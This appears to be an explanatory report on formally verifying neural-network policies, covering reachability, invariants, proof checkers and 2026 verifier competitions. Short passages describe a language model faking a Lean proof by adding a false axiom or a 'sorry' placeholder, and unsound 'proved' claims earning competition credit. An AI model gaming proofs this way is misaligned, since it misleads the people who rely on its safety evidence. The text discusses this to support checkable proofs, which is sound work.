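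Memory also limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. Standard programs for calculating linear bounds keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors. This makes room for larger networks but does not reduce the number of cases that an exact search might need to check.

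### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks. They use attention, which multiplies calculated values together, and softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Neither can be split into a finite number of linear cases, as a ReLU can, so verifiers have to approximate them with bounds.

The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny by current standards, with only two or three layers. Their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and the problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1 part in 255. The designers removed the problems that could be proved with a basic bound. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 within 100 seconds each.

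A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. This may be a real advance, but the designers had also removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so a mistaken proof would be hard to detect.

For a language model, even stating the property is difficult. GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, too many for a verifier to try. A region of similar numbers inside the model also does not correspond neatly to a set of sentences with similar meanings.

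*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a check of whether small numerical disturbances could change the next word predicted by the full GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified about 40% of 50 samples. These certificates may not be strict proofs, because the method relies on an estimate of the error multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers used a factor of 2, and none of the certificates conflicted with their tests. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54%. If the researchers chose the factor because it agreed with a set of tests, it could still be too small for other inputs.

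Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT (2026), in which members of the NeuralSAT verifier team have started working towards a method for large GPT models. No competition result yet comes close to a proof that covers everything a modern language model might do.

Engineers can instead verify a small network that works alongside a language model. In another set of competition problems, networks with 128 ReLUs classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier then had to show that the network classified every point in the box correctly.

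α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs have a similar limitation, since they cover a new rewording only if its numbers also fall inside the box.

### Mapping the unsafe region

A single counterexample shows that a policy has a fault, but not how large the fault is. Some methods therefore try to find all the inputs in X that lead to unsafe outputs. If f is the policy, this set is

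Γ = {x in X : f(x) is in Y}.

If the limit for the small network were 1.5 instead of 3, the unsafe region would be the strip where x₁ is above 0.75, plus two small triangles beside it where x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ is above 1.5. Together they make up about 14% of the possible inputs. Engineers who know where the unsafe region is could collect more training data from it, or add a rule that replaces the policy's action there.

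Calculating the exact region is even harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues describe the problem as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The exact result may also consist of so many small pieces that it fills the computer's memory and is of little use to a reader.

Approximate methods are much faster. The survey compares four methods on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network:

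| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

PREMAP uses linear bounds and branch and bound, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also use random samples and accept a small probability of error. RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration. On a harder task, in which aircraft have to join a formation, RF-ProVe found 90% of the region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP found 79% in 656 seconds. But ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on two other tasks.

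A map that covers 90% of the unsafe region helps engineers repair a policy, but it does not prove that the remaining inputs are safe. To prove that, they need an over-approximation, which is a region that contains every unsafe input, so any input outside it is safe. Marzari and colleagues describe a method that calculates such a region by working backwards from the unsafe outputs, but it is still too slow for large policies.

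Other methods limit the probability of an unsafe action rather than ruling one out with certainty. One of them, PT-LiRPA, combines linear bounds with random sampling to estimate how likely an unsafe action is within a region of inputs. A result might be that the vehicle's network fails to brake for at most 0.1% of the gaps and speeds in X.

Such a percentage can be misleading because a vehicle does not encounter all gaps and speeds equally often. Suppose the network's only fault is that it holds the vehicle's speed constant when the speed is above 19.9 metres per second and the gap is between 59 and 60 metres. If speeds range up to 20 metres per second and gaps up to 200 metres, the fault affects only 1/40,000 of the possible inputs. But a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second makes a decision every 20 metres, so on about one approach in 20 it will make one within that metre. It will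 then continue at the same speed for another second, leaving less than the 40 metres it needs to stop.

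## Proving safety over whole runs of a policy

A proof about single decisions covers each situation separately, so it can miss small errors that add up over a run. Suppose a verifier proves that no single decision of a lane-keeping policy moves the vehicle more than 1 centimetre off course. If the errors all point the same way, the vehicle can still be a metre off course after a hundred decisions.

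To rule this out, the verifier has to analyse the policy together with an environment model. For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, the model gives the gap d′ and speed v′ one second after each decision:

- If the vehicle keeps its speed, d′ = d − v and v′ = v.
- If it brakes from at least 5 metres per second, d′ = d − v + 2.5 and v′ = v − 5.
- If it brakes from a lower speed, it stops within the second, so d′ = d − v²/10 and v′ = 0.

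The policy picks the action and the model gives the result, so together they form one rule that maps each state to the next.

### Following a set of states through time

A simulation follows one run at a time. Reachability analysis follows every run from a whole set of starting states:

1. Find which actions the policy can take in the current set.
2. Apply the environment model to find where those actions lead.
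3. Enclose the result in a simple shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain every possible next state.
4. Check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, go back to step 1 with the enclosure as the new set.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on applying that verifier to controllers, calls the resulting series of sets a forward reachable tube. If the tube contains no unsafe states, no run can reach one.

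Suppose the vehicle's policy brakes only when the rule d ≤ v + v²/10 requires it, and the vehicle starts at 10 metres per second with a gap of 25 to 35 metres.

| Time | Speed (metres per second) | Gap (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 25 to 35 |
| 1 second | 10 | 15 to 25 |
| 2 seconds | 5, if it has braked | 7.5 to 12.5 |
| 2 seconds | 10, if it has not | More than 10, up to 15 |
| 3 seconds | 5 | More than 2.5, up to 7.5 |
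| 3 seconds | 0 | 5 |
| 4 seconds | 0 | More than 0, up to 5 |

After four seconds, the vehicle has stopped short of the obstacle in every case.

The result depends on dividing the set of states after the first second. At 10 metres per second the policy brakes at gaps up to 20 metres, so it brakes in only some of these states. A cruder verifier might apply both actions to every state because each occurs somewhere in the set. It would then include a vehicle that keeps its speed when it is 15 metres from the obstacle and is 5 metres away a second later, when it needs 10 metres to stop. The policy never does this, so the verifier would raise a false alarm.

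The table checks the gap only once a second. That is enough here because the gap never grows, so if it is positive at the end of a second, it was positive throughout that second. A drone, however, could clip the corner of a building between two decisions, so tools for such systems also enclose the motion in between.

### How the enclosure error grows

Each enclosure may include states the system cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward along with the reachable ones. Manganaris and colleagues, in their survey of robot policies, mention a well-known form of this problem, the wrapping effect. Suppose the set of reachable states is a square that turns 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier always uses an upright box as the enclosure. The first box must be √2 times as wide as the square. The verifier then turns that whole box and encloses it in another that is √2 times wider still.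 After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

The error also depends on whether the verifier analyses the policy and the environment together. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) compared several methods on an object that moves along a line while a small network controls its acceleration. The error in this table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around a sample of real runs, minus 1.

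| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and motion analysed separately (CL-CROWN) | 0.023 seconds | 654,556 |
| Analysed together, with linear programming (Reach-LP) | 0.017 seconds | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, with the starting set in 16 pieces | 0.263 seconds | 34 |
| Analysed together, with a tighter approximation (Reach-SDP) | 43 seconds | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, with the starting set in 16 pieces | 670 seconds | 12 |

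Joint analysis reduced the error about 400-fold without taking longer. The separate method bounds the network's possible accelerations and then applies the extremes to every state, the mistake that caused the false alarm above. Dividing the starting set also helped a lot, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. For example, halving the range of each of 12 measurements gives 4,096 pieces. The error grew over the course of the run with every method.

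Another remedy is to bound each later state with formulas in terms of the starting state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call this "symbolic" reachability, and call drawing a fresh box at every step "concrete" reachability. For the turning square, the formulas would show that every point returns to its starting place after eight steps. Their tool, CLIPPER, first uses the concrete method, which takes less computation, and then uses the symbolic method where the concrete one fails. CLIPPER can also divide the set of states partway through a run, which made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times as tight as dividing only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

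Even a tight tube covers only a limited time. Four seconds are enough for the vehicle, because by then it has stopped and will stay where it is, but a proof that a drone is safe for 50 steps does not show that it is safe at the 51st.

### An invariant that holds for ever

An inductive invariant can prove that a policy is safe over runs of any length. It is a condition that is true in every starting state and that each step preserves, so it is true in every state of every run. If no unsafe state satisfies the condition, no run reaches an unsafe state.

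For the vehicle, the invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance:

d > v²/10.

This is true at the start by assumption, and no state with d ≤ 0 satisfies it. It remains to show that each of the three possible steps preserves it.

The policy may keep its speed only when d > v + v²/10. The speed then stays at v, and the new gap is d − v, which is still more than v²/10.

**Braking from 5 metres per second or more.** The new speed is v − 5, so the new stopping distance is

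(v − 5)²/10 = v²/10 − v + 2.5.

The new gap is d − v + 2.5. The stopping distance has also changed by −v + 2.5, so the gap still exceeds it by as much as before.

If the vehicle brakes from a speed v of less than 5 metres per second, it stops after v²/10 metres. The gap was longer than that, so the remaining gap is still greater than the stopping distance, which is now zero.

The vehicle therefore never hits the obstacle, however long the run. The proof covers every permitted starting gap and speed. It requires only one thing of the policy, that it obey the braking rule, so it applies equally to a tree, a program or a network. Once a neural network verifier has proved that a network's individual decisions obey the rule, this argument extends the result to whole runs without using enclosures that grow over time.

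The hard part is finding the invariant. Here the physics of braking suggests it, but the more obvious condition d > 0 would not work. A vehicle 1 metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second satisfies d > 0 and crashes within a second. No run from a safe start leads to that state, but a proof by induction must consider every state that satisfies the condition.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

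A barrier certificate expresses an invariant as a function. The function is at or above some threshold in every unsafe state and below it in every starting state, and every step from a state below the threshold leads to another state below it. For the vehicle, v²/10 − d is such a function, with a threshold of zero.

Barriers show that something bad never happens, but proving that the system settles where it should takes a Lyapunov function. This function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs, like the energy of a swinging pendulum that friction brings to rest. If the vehicle brakes continuously, its speed is such a function.

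Some tasks need both kinds of proof. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, describe a combined certificate for systems that must reach a goal and avoid danger on the way. It is a function V with four properties:

- V is never less than a number γ.
- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, and α is greater than β.
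- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

A run starts with V at or below β, and V can only fall until the run reaches the goal, so V never reaches the unsafe level α. V also cannot fall for ever, because γ is its minimum. If β is 10, γ is 0 and ε is 0.5, the run must reach the goal within 20 steps.

Mandal and colleagues used this method on a spacecraft that has to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. They trained two neural networks together, one to steer and one to compute V, and checked the four properties with Marabou, a successor to the verifier Reluplex. Whenever Marabou found a counterexample, they added it to the training data and trained again. The resulting controller was proven to obey the speed limit and eventually arrive. The proof depends only on the four properties, so nobody has to trust the network that computes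 V. But, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a learned certificate is one more network to verify.

### Looking back over several steps

A verifier can sometimes prove safety with a simple condition such as d > 0 if it considers several states in a row. In k-induction, it proves that the condition holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever the condition holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

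For the vehicle, d > 0 works with k = 5. Suppose the speed is 20 metres per second and the gap is 39.9 metres, slightly too short for the vehicle to stop. The vehicle brakes, and its gaps at successive decisions are 39.9, 22.4, 9.9 and 2.4 metres before it hits the obstacle. Four safe states in a row therefore don't guarantee a fifth. But at speeds up to 20 metres per second, a vehicle that cannot stop in time always crashes within four seconds. If a run contains five safe states in a row, the vehicle had room to stop at the first of them, and the next state is safe too. The verifier gets the same result as before without anyone having to come up with v²/10.

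Mandal and colleagues adapted k-induction to show that their spacecraft makes progress toward its target. Its distance from the target does not fall at every step, so they proved that within k steps either the distance or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount. Speed cannot keep falling forever, so the craft must eventually move closer. They divided the states into 71 regions and proved the property in all of them, with k from 1 to 12. The proof took under 2 seconds for the median region and 72 minutes for the slowest.

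This does not prove that the craft will dock. The researchers would also need to show that a craft moving towards its target keeps getting closer, which they left for later. They unsuccessfully tried reachability methods on the same task. One method divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the craft could enter from each. The researchers kept finding loops among the cells, even as they made the cells smaller, and any loop prevents a proof of arrival because the craft might go round it for ever.

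### What tools could prove in 2026

An annual competition is the best guide to what current tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth year, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers.

The adaptive cruise control benchmark resembles the vehicle example, but the obstacle is another moving car. The front car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 metres per second and suddenly slows down. The rear car starts at about 30 metres per second. A network with five layers of 20 units chooses the rear car's acceleration ten times a second, based on that car's speed, the gap between the cars, their relative speed and two settings. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at its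 starting speed. CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove that it does.

CORA also found real faults in a benchmark whose networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The other aircraft is about 130 feet below, the pilot is already descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each second for the next ten seconds. The pilot can respond to each instruction with a range of accelerations. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA proved the property for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer, only the slowest descent passed.

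The violations are conclusive because the benchmark permits both ways of flying. The proof for the slowest descent may not hold for the original benchmark, which covers every possible sequence of choices. Always moving closer may not be the most dangerous sequence, since a different choice now could lead to worse advice later.

Results also depend on how the tools model time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a controller for a simple pendulum works, but immrax found a run in which it fails. The results differ because immrax assumes the network adjusts its output continuously, while in the benchmark the network does so 20 times a second, so immrax's results apply to slightly different systems.

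The tools differed most on two other benchmarks. In one, a spacecraft has to obey a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another craft to dock. In the other, a robot has to drive round an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The robot has two alternative controllers, which are networks of the same size trained in different ways.

| Tool | Docking | Navigation, standard training | Navigation, robust training |
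|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Undecided after 95 seconds | Proved in 412 seconds | Proved in 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | No result listed | Proved in 135 seconds | Proved in 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | Undecided after 7.5 seconds | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | No result listed | No result listed | Proved in 33 seconds, with continuous control |

The docking controller seems to work in simulations, but the set that CORA computes grows explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this growth to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the craft's distance. The narrow margin at the start probably matters too. The fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the shortest permitted distance is 0.403, so an enclosure error of 0.01 is enough to cause a false alarm. JuliaReach did prove the property when its developers halved the range of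 starting speeds, which leaves a much wider margin. Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools, including CLIPPER and CORA, on discrete-time versions of these benchmarks, and none could settle the docking benchmark either.

Frequent decisions also make verification harder. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so verifying it takes 500 rounds of enclosure. CORA could verify the controller only after CORA's developers shrank the starting range of each of the four measurements to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original starting set.

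These networks have at most a thousand units each, which makes them far smaller than the networks that verifiers can check one decision at a time. The tools could settle almost the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### Training a policy so that it can be verified

On the navigation task, CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. Both networks have two layers of 64 units, so the difference came from training. The researchers trained the robust controller on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. Engineers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training begins.

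Mandal and colleagues had to redesign their spacecraft controller before they could verify it. The first version had two layers of 256 units, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round. They cut the layers to 20 units, switched to ReLUs, removed two inputs related to speed and changed the reward to match the distance measure in the proof. They also started the craft within 5 metres of its target during training instead of 150. The new controller flew almost straight to the target, and the proof succeeded. Some of these changes made the task easier, so the improvement involved a trade-off.

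Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use the verifier during training. They start with a policy from an existing safe reinforcement learning method and train it until the verifier can prove that it is safe for one step, then two, and so on. The training penalises the policy whenever the verifier's enclosure overlaps an unsafe state. They also record starting regions that came close to danger at earlier steps, so that the policy does not become unsafe there again. If some starting states still lack a proof at the end, they train separate versions of the policy for them, and the vehicle selects a version according to where it starts.

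The table compares this method with the best result from six other safe-learning methods. The number of steps is the length of the longest run that the verifier could prove safe from every starting state.

| Task | Steps proved | Best of the others | Average reward | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
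| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The loss of reward was small on three tasks, but on lane following the policy earned 44% less than the best alternative. The other methods were at a disadvantage in the comparison because none of them trains against this verifier. On lane following, their policies were safe in at least 99.9% of sampled runs. The verifier could not prove any of them safe from every starting state for more than eight steps, but it could prove 80 safe steps for 88.5% to 99.8% of the starting regions, depending on the method. These policies may have been nearly as safe in practice but harder to verify.

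Wu and colleagues also tested their own policies from 10 million sampled starting states for each task and found no violations in 500 steps, far more steps than the proofs cover. The proofs apply to neural networks that approximate how each vehicle moves, so how well they apply to a real vehicle depends on how accurate the approximation is.

Training a policy against a check usually makes the check less informative, because the policy can learn to pass a fixed set of tests without becoming safe. A sound verifier is an exception, because its proof holds for the finished policy and the model of the environment even if the policy was trained to make the proof succeed. Training can still exploit an error in the model or a bug in the verifier.

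Engineers can also repair a policy after a failed proof. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method that uses a failed reachability analysis to identify which of the controller's outputs have to change. The method is designed for controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells. Reachability analysis is much easier for these controllers because the verifier does not have to bound a network's output over a continuous range.

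### When the environment is random

The proofs so far assume that an action always has the same result. If the randomness is bounded, reachability analysis can include every possible disturbance in its enclosures. In one ARCH benchmark, the disturbance is a small error in a car's acceleration.

Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, are rarely strong but have no firm limit. Everett suggests choosing a range that contains the disturbance with high probability. The remaining risk accumulates over the steps of a run. If the range covers 99.9% of gusts at each step, the chance that at least one of 50 gusts falls outside it can be as high as 5%. The proof does not apply to runs where this happens.

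Probabilistic model checking calculates the risk directly. Once the policy is fixed, it determines the action in every state, so only chance affects what happens next. Let p(s) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe and 0 if no run from s can become unsafe. For every other state, it is the average over the possible next states:

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) p(s′),

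where π(s) is the policy's action. With a finite number of states, this is a system of linear equations that a computer can solve.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes have a 1% chance of not responding in any given second. At 10 metres per second with a gap of 19 metres, the policy brakes. If the brakes fail, the vehicle is 9 metres away a second later and needs 10 metres to stop, so it crashes. If they work, the vehicle slows to 5 metres per second, travels on for a second and brakes again with 6.5 metres left. A failure at that point also causes a crash. The total probability of a crash is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

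A worst-case verifier would report only that a crash is possible, which is true of any vehicle whose brakes can fail. The probability of a crash is more useful, because engineers can set a limit for it and see how much braking earlier lowers it.

The same approach works for temporal-logic rules, such as visiting one office before another. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues that bounds the probability of satisfying such rules. The model checker has to track both the state of the world and how much of the rule the run has fulfilled, so the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

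If there are too many states to solve exact equations, engineers can simulate runs and use statistics to put an upper bound on the crash rate. After 3,000 independent runs without a crash, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million such runs. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overstate them.

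### When several agents interact

A safety proof that assumes fixed obstacles can fail when a second agent is present. Suppose two vehicles with the same proven policy approach each other head-on, each at 10 metres per second. The policy's rule requires braking only within 20 metres of an obstacle, so neither vehicle has to brake when they are 39 metres apart. At the next decision, a second later, they are 19 metres apart and both brake. Each needs 10 metres to stop, so they collide at about 2 metres per second each, even though both obeyed the braking rule at every decision.

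The repair is an invariant for the pair. If the speeds are v₁ and v₂, the gap must always exceed v₁²/10 + v₂²/10, and both vehicles must brake whenever

d ≤ v₁ + v₂ + v₁²/10 + v₂²/10.

Each vehicle now needs the other's speed, and the proof holds only if both follow the rule. If the other vehicle might have a different policy, the verifier has to allow for anything its driver could do. The vehicle being verified then has to be much more cautious, and no policy can prevent a collision with a driver who is determined to cause one.

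Marzari and colleagues suggest checking each member of a cooperating team separately and treating the team as unsafe if any member can break the property. This avoids analysing all the agents at once, but they do not settle when separate checks are enough. They were not enough for the two vehicles, because each satisfied a property that did not protect the pair. A joint analysis would catch the fault, but the number of states to check grows quickly with each added vehicle. If the sensors report whole numbers, one vehicle has 3,131 combinations of gap and speed, two such vehicles have about 9.8 million joint states, and three have about 31 billion.

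## Proof checkers and machine-checkable evidence

A reader can follow the proof that the vehicle never hits the obstacle in a few minutes. A proof about a neural network may have millions of steps, and the verifier that found it often prints only "proved". Anyone who relies on that result has to trust a large program, and perhaps also whoever ran it. They can avoid this if the verifier writes out its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check.

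### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula described "proof-carrying code", a way to run software from a stranger safely. It works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes the rules that any program must obey, for example that it never reads another program's memory.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rules.
3. The recipient's own software reads the program and works out exactly which statement the proof has to establish.
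4. A proof checker goes through the proof and accepts the program only if every step is valid.

Step 3 stops the producer from attaching a valid proof about some other program. If someone alters the program in transit, either the checker rejects it because the proof no longer matches, or the altered program still obeys the rules.

The producer has the hard task of finding the proof, and the recipient needs to trust only the software in steps 3 and 4. The producer can therefore be a learning algorithm or a language model that nobody trusts, like the careless or dishonest mathematician in Skalse's comparison. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) applies the idea to programs that contain neural networks.

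### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. Its proof checker is a program known as the kernel.

Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose f is a proof that if d > 20, then d > 0, and h is a proof that d > 20. Then f(h) is a proof that d > 0. Lean's kernel checks that h proves exactly what f requires. If h proved only that d > 10, the kernel would reject f(h), even though d > 10 also implies d > 0.

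Lean's logic consists of a small number of rules, so the kernel does not have to search for anything. The programs that search for proofs can be large and unreliable. If one of them, or a language model, makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so the user loses some time but does not prove anything false.

A recipient still has to trust the kernel, which is several thousand lines of code, and the axioms, which are statements a proof may use without justification. A proof's author can add new axioms. If a language model adds the axiom that the vehicle always brakes in time, it can prove the braking rule in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. A recipient should first run Lean's built-in command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry" placeholders.

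Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, translate the program and the property to be proved into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver called Z3. The solver fills in most of the proof steps, which saves the author effort. However, the recipient has to trust the translation and the solver, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

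### Verifying the vehicle's program

Suppose the vehicle's policy is a program that returns "brake" if d ≤ v + v²/10 and "keep speed" otherwise. The property is that d > 0 throughout every run. The author supplies a lemma, the invariant d > v²/10, because a tool may not find it alone. The proof then breaks down into separate statements, or obligations:

| Obligation | Statement to prove |
|---|---|
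| Starting states | d > v²/10 |
| Keeping speed | If d > v²/10 and d > v + v²/10, then d − v > v²/10 |
| Braking from 5 metres per second or more | If d > v²/10, then d − v + 2.5 > (v − 5)²/10 |
| Braking from a lower speed | If d > v²/10, then d − v²/10 > 0 |
| Safety | If d > v²/10, then d > 0 |

The condition d > v + v²/10 in the second row comes from the program, which keeps the speed only when its test for braking fails. An automatic tool can prove all five rows with school algebra, and the checker then confirms the result.

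If the program used the weaker rule of braking only when d ≤ v²/10, the second row would lose that condition. The row would then become "if d > v²/10, then d − v > v²/10", which is false in the earlier example of 20 metres per second and 45 metres. A false statement has no valid proof, so a sound checker would reject any proof offered for this program.

The last step is to compile the program, or translate it into instructions for the vehicle's processor. The proof treats v² as an ordinary number, but a small processor might store it in eight bits, which hold values only up to 255. At 17 metres per second, v² is 289, and the processor would store 289 − 256 = 33. The program would then not brake until the gap was 20 metres, although the rule requires it to brake at 45.9 metres.

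Engineers can prevent this with a tool such as Verus, which requires a proof that the result of every calculation fits in its storage. Proofs can also cover the compiler, as with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation preserves a program's behaviour.

If the policy is a neural network, no line of code supplies the condition in the second row, so someone has to prove separately that the network obeys the braking rule. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network into a proof assistant such as Lean may crash it, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. In practice, engineers use a neural network verifier and import its answer. LeanDojo's *Verification*, a guide to a Lean library for neural networks, classes an imported answer as an assumption if nobody has rechecked it. Even if all five obligations are proved in Lean,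 the claim that the vehicle never crashes would still depend on the verifier.

### Why "proved" is harder to confirm than "violated"

The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers treats counterexamples and claims of "proved" differently because a counterexample is much easier to confirm. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample, or the claim of "proved" stands.

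A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing is risky, but a guess that nobody refutes earns the same points as a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them is unsafe. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs.

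Testing verifiers on problems with known answers is a partial remedy. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains networks that have hidden counterexamples ordinary searches tend to miss, so a verifier that reports "proved" on one of these networks is wrong. The competition uses a set of this kind and the networks that encode logic puzzles. A verifier that passes these tests may still be wrong about other networks.

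The question matters more now that AI systems write verifiers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up. The table shows Vibecheck's results beside those of some other tools.

| Tool | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | None listed |
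| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column combines different kinds of error. Some are false claims of "proved", which could lead someone to deploy an unsafe policy. Others are reports of a violation with an invalid or missing counterexample, which count as errors even if the network really was unsafe. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, which is consistent with Agate having none credited. Many of its 955 errors may therefore be correct verdicts with unusable counterexample files. Ladner and colleagues do not break down NeuralSAT's 94 errors, so the total does not show how often the tool called an unsafe network safe.

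Vibecheck's clean record is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the problems where no other tool searched in the right place for a counterexample. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs. A checker could then test each of Vibecheck's 1,947 claims separately, so it would hardly matter where the verifier came from.

### Writing out a proof about a network

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) showed how a verifier can do this. The two-ReLU network from earlier illustrates the method. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the property to check is that y never exceeds 3.

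Let z₁ and z₂ be the totals entering the two units, and r₁ and r₂ the values leaving them. The network then consists of three equations:

- z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0
- z₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0
- y − r₁ − r₂ = 0

An active unit's r equals its z, and an inactive unit's r is 0. For each of the four cases, the verifier records a weight for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results.

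| First unit | Second unit | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1, 1, 1 | y − 2x₁ = 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 1, 0, 1 | y − x₁ − x₂ = 0 |
| Inactive | Active | 0, 1, 1 | y − x₁ + x₂ = 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0, 0, 1 | y = 0 |

A counterexample would have y greater than 3. In the first row, 2x₁ is at most 2, so the left side would be more than 1 and could not equal 0. The other rows lead to a contradiction in the same way. The weights are the proof, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution.

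The checker needs only multiplication, addition and comparison to check the weights, even if finding them took a long search. It must also confirm that the equations match the network and that the cases cover both states of every unit the verifier split.

Isac and colleagues added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported 113 properties as true, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million cases, or about 13,000 per property. The checker accepted every case for 97 of the properties. Across the other 16, it rejected the weights in 77 cases, probably because of rounding errors. The researchers passed these 77 cases to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each one in under 20 seconds, so all 113 of Marabou's conclusions were right.

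Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them usually took much less time than finding them. But the full slowdown is larger, because the researchers had to switch off some methods that make Marabou fast. The proofs also left out an initial step in which Marabou simplifies the problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the disabled methods and the memory that large proofs take up as the main obstacles to using proofs on larger networks.

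Some proofs that a network is safe may be unavoidably long, whereas a counterexample is always short because it is just a list of inputs. Isac and colleagues point out that a way to produce short proofs for every safe network would show that NP equals coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open question in the theory of computation, and most researchers expect the answer to be no.

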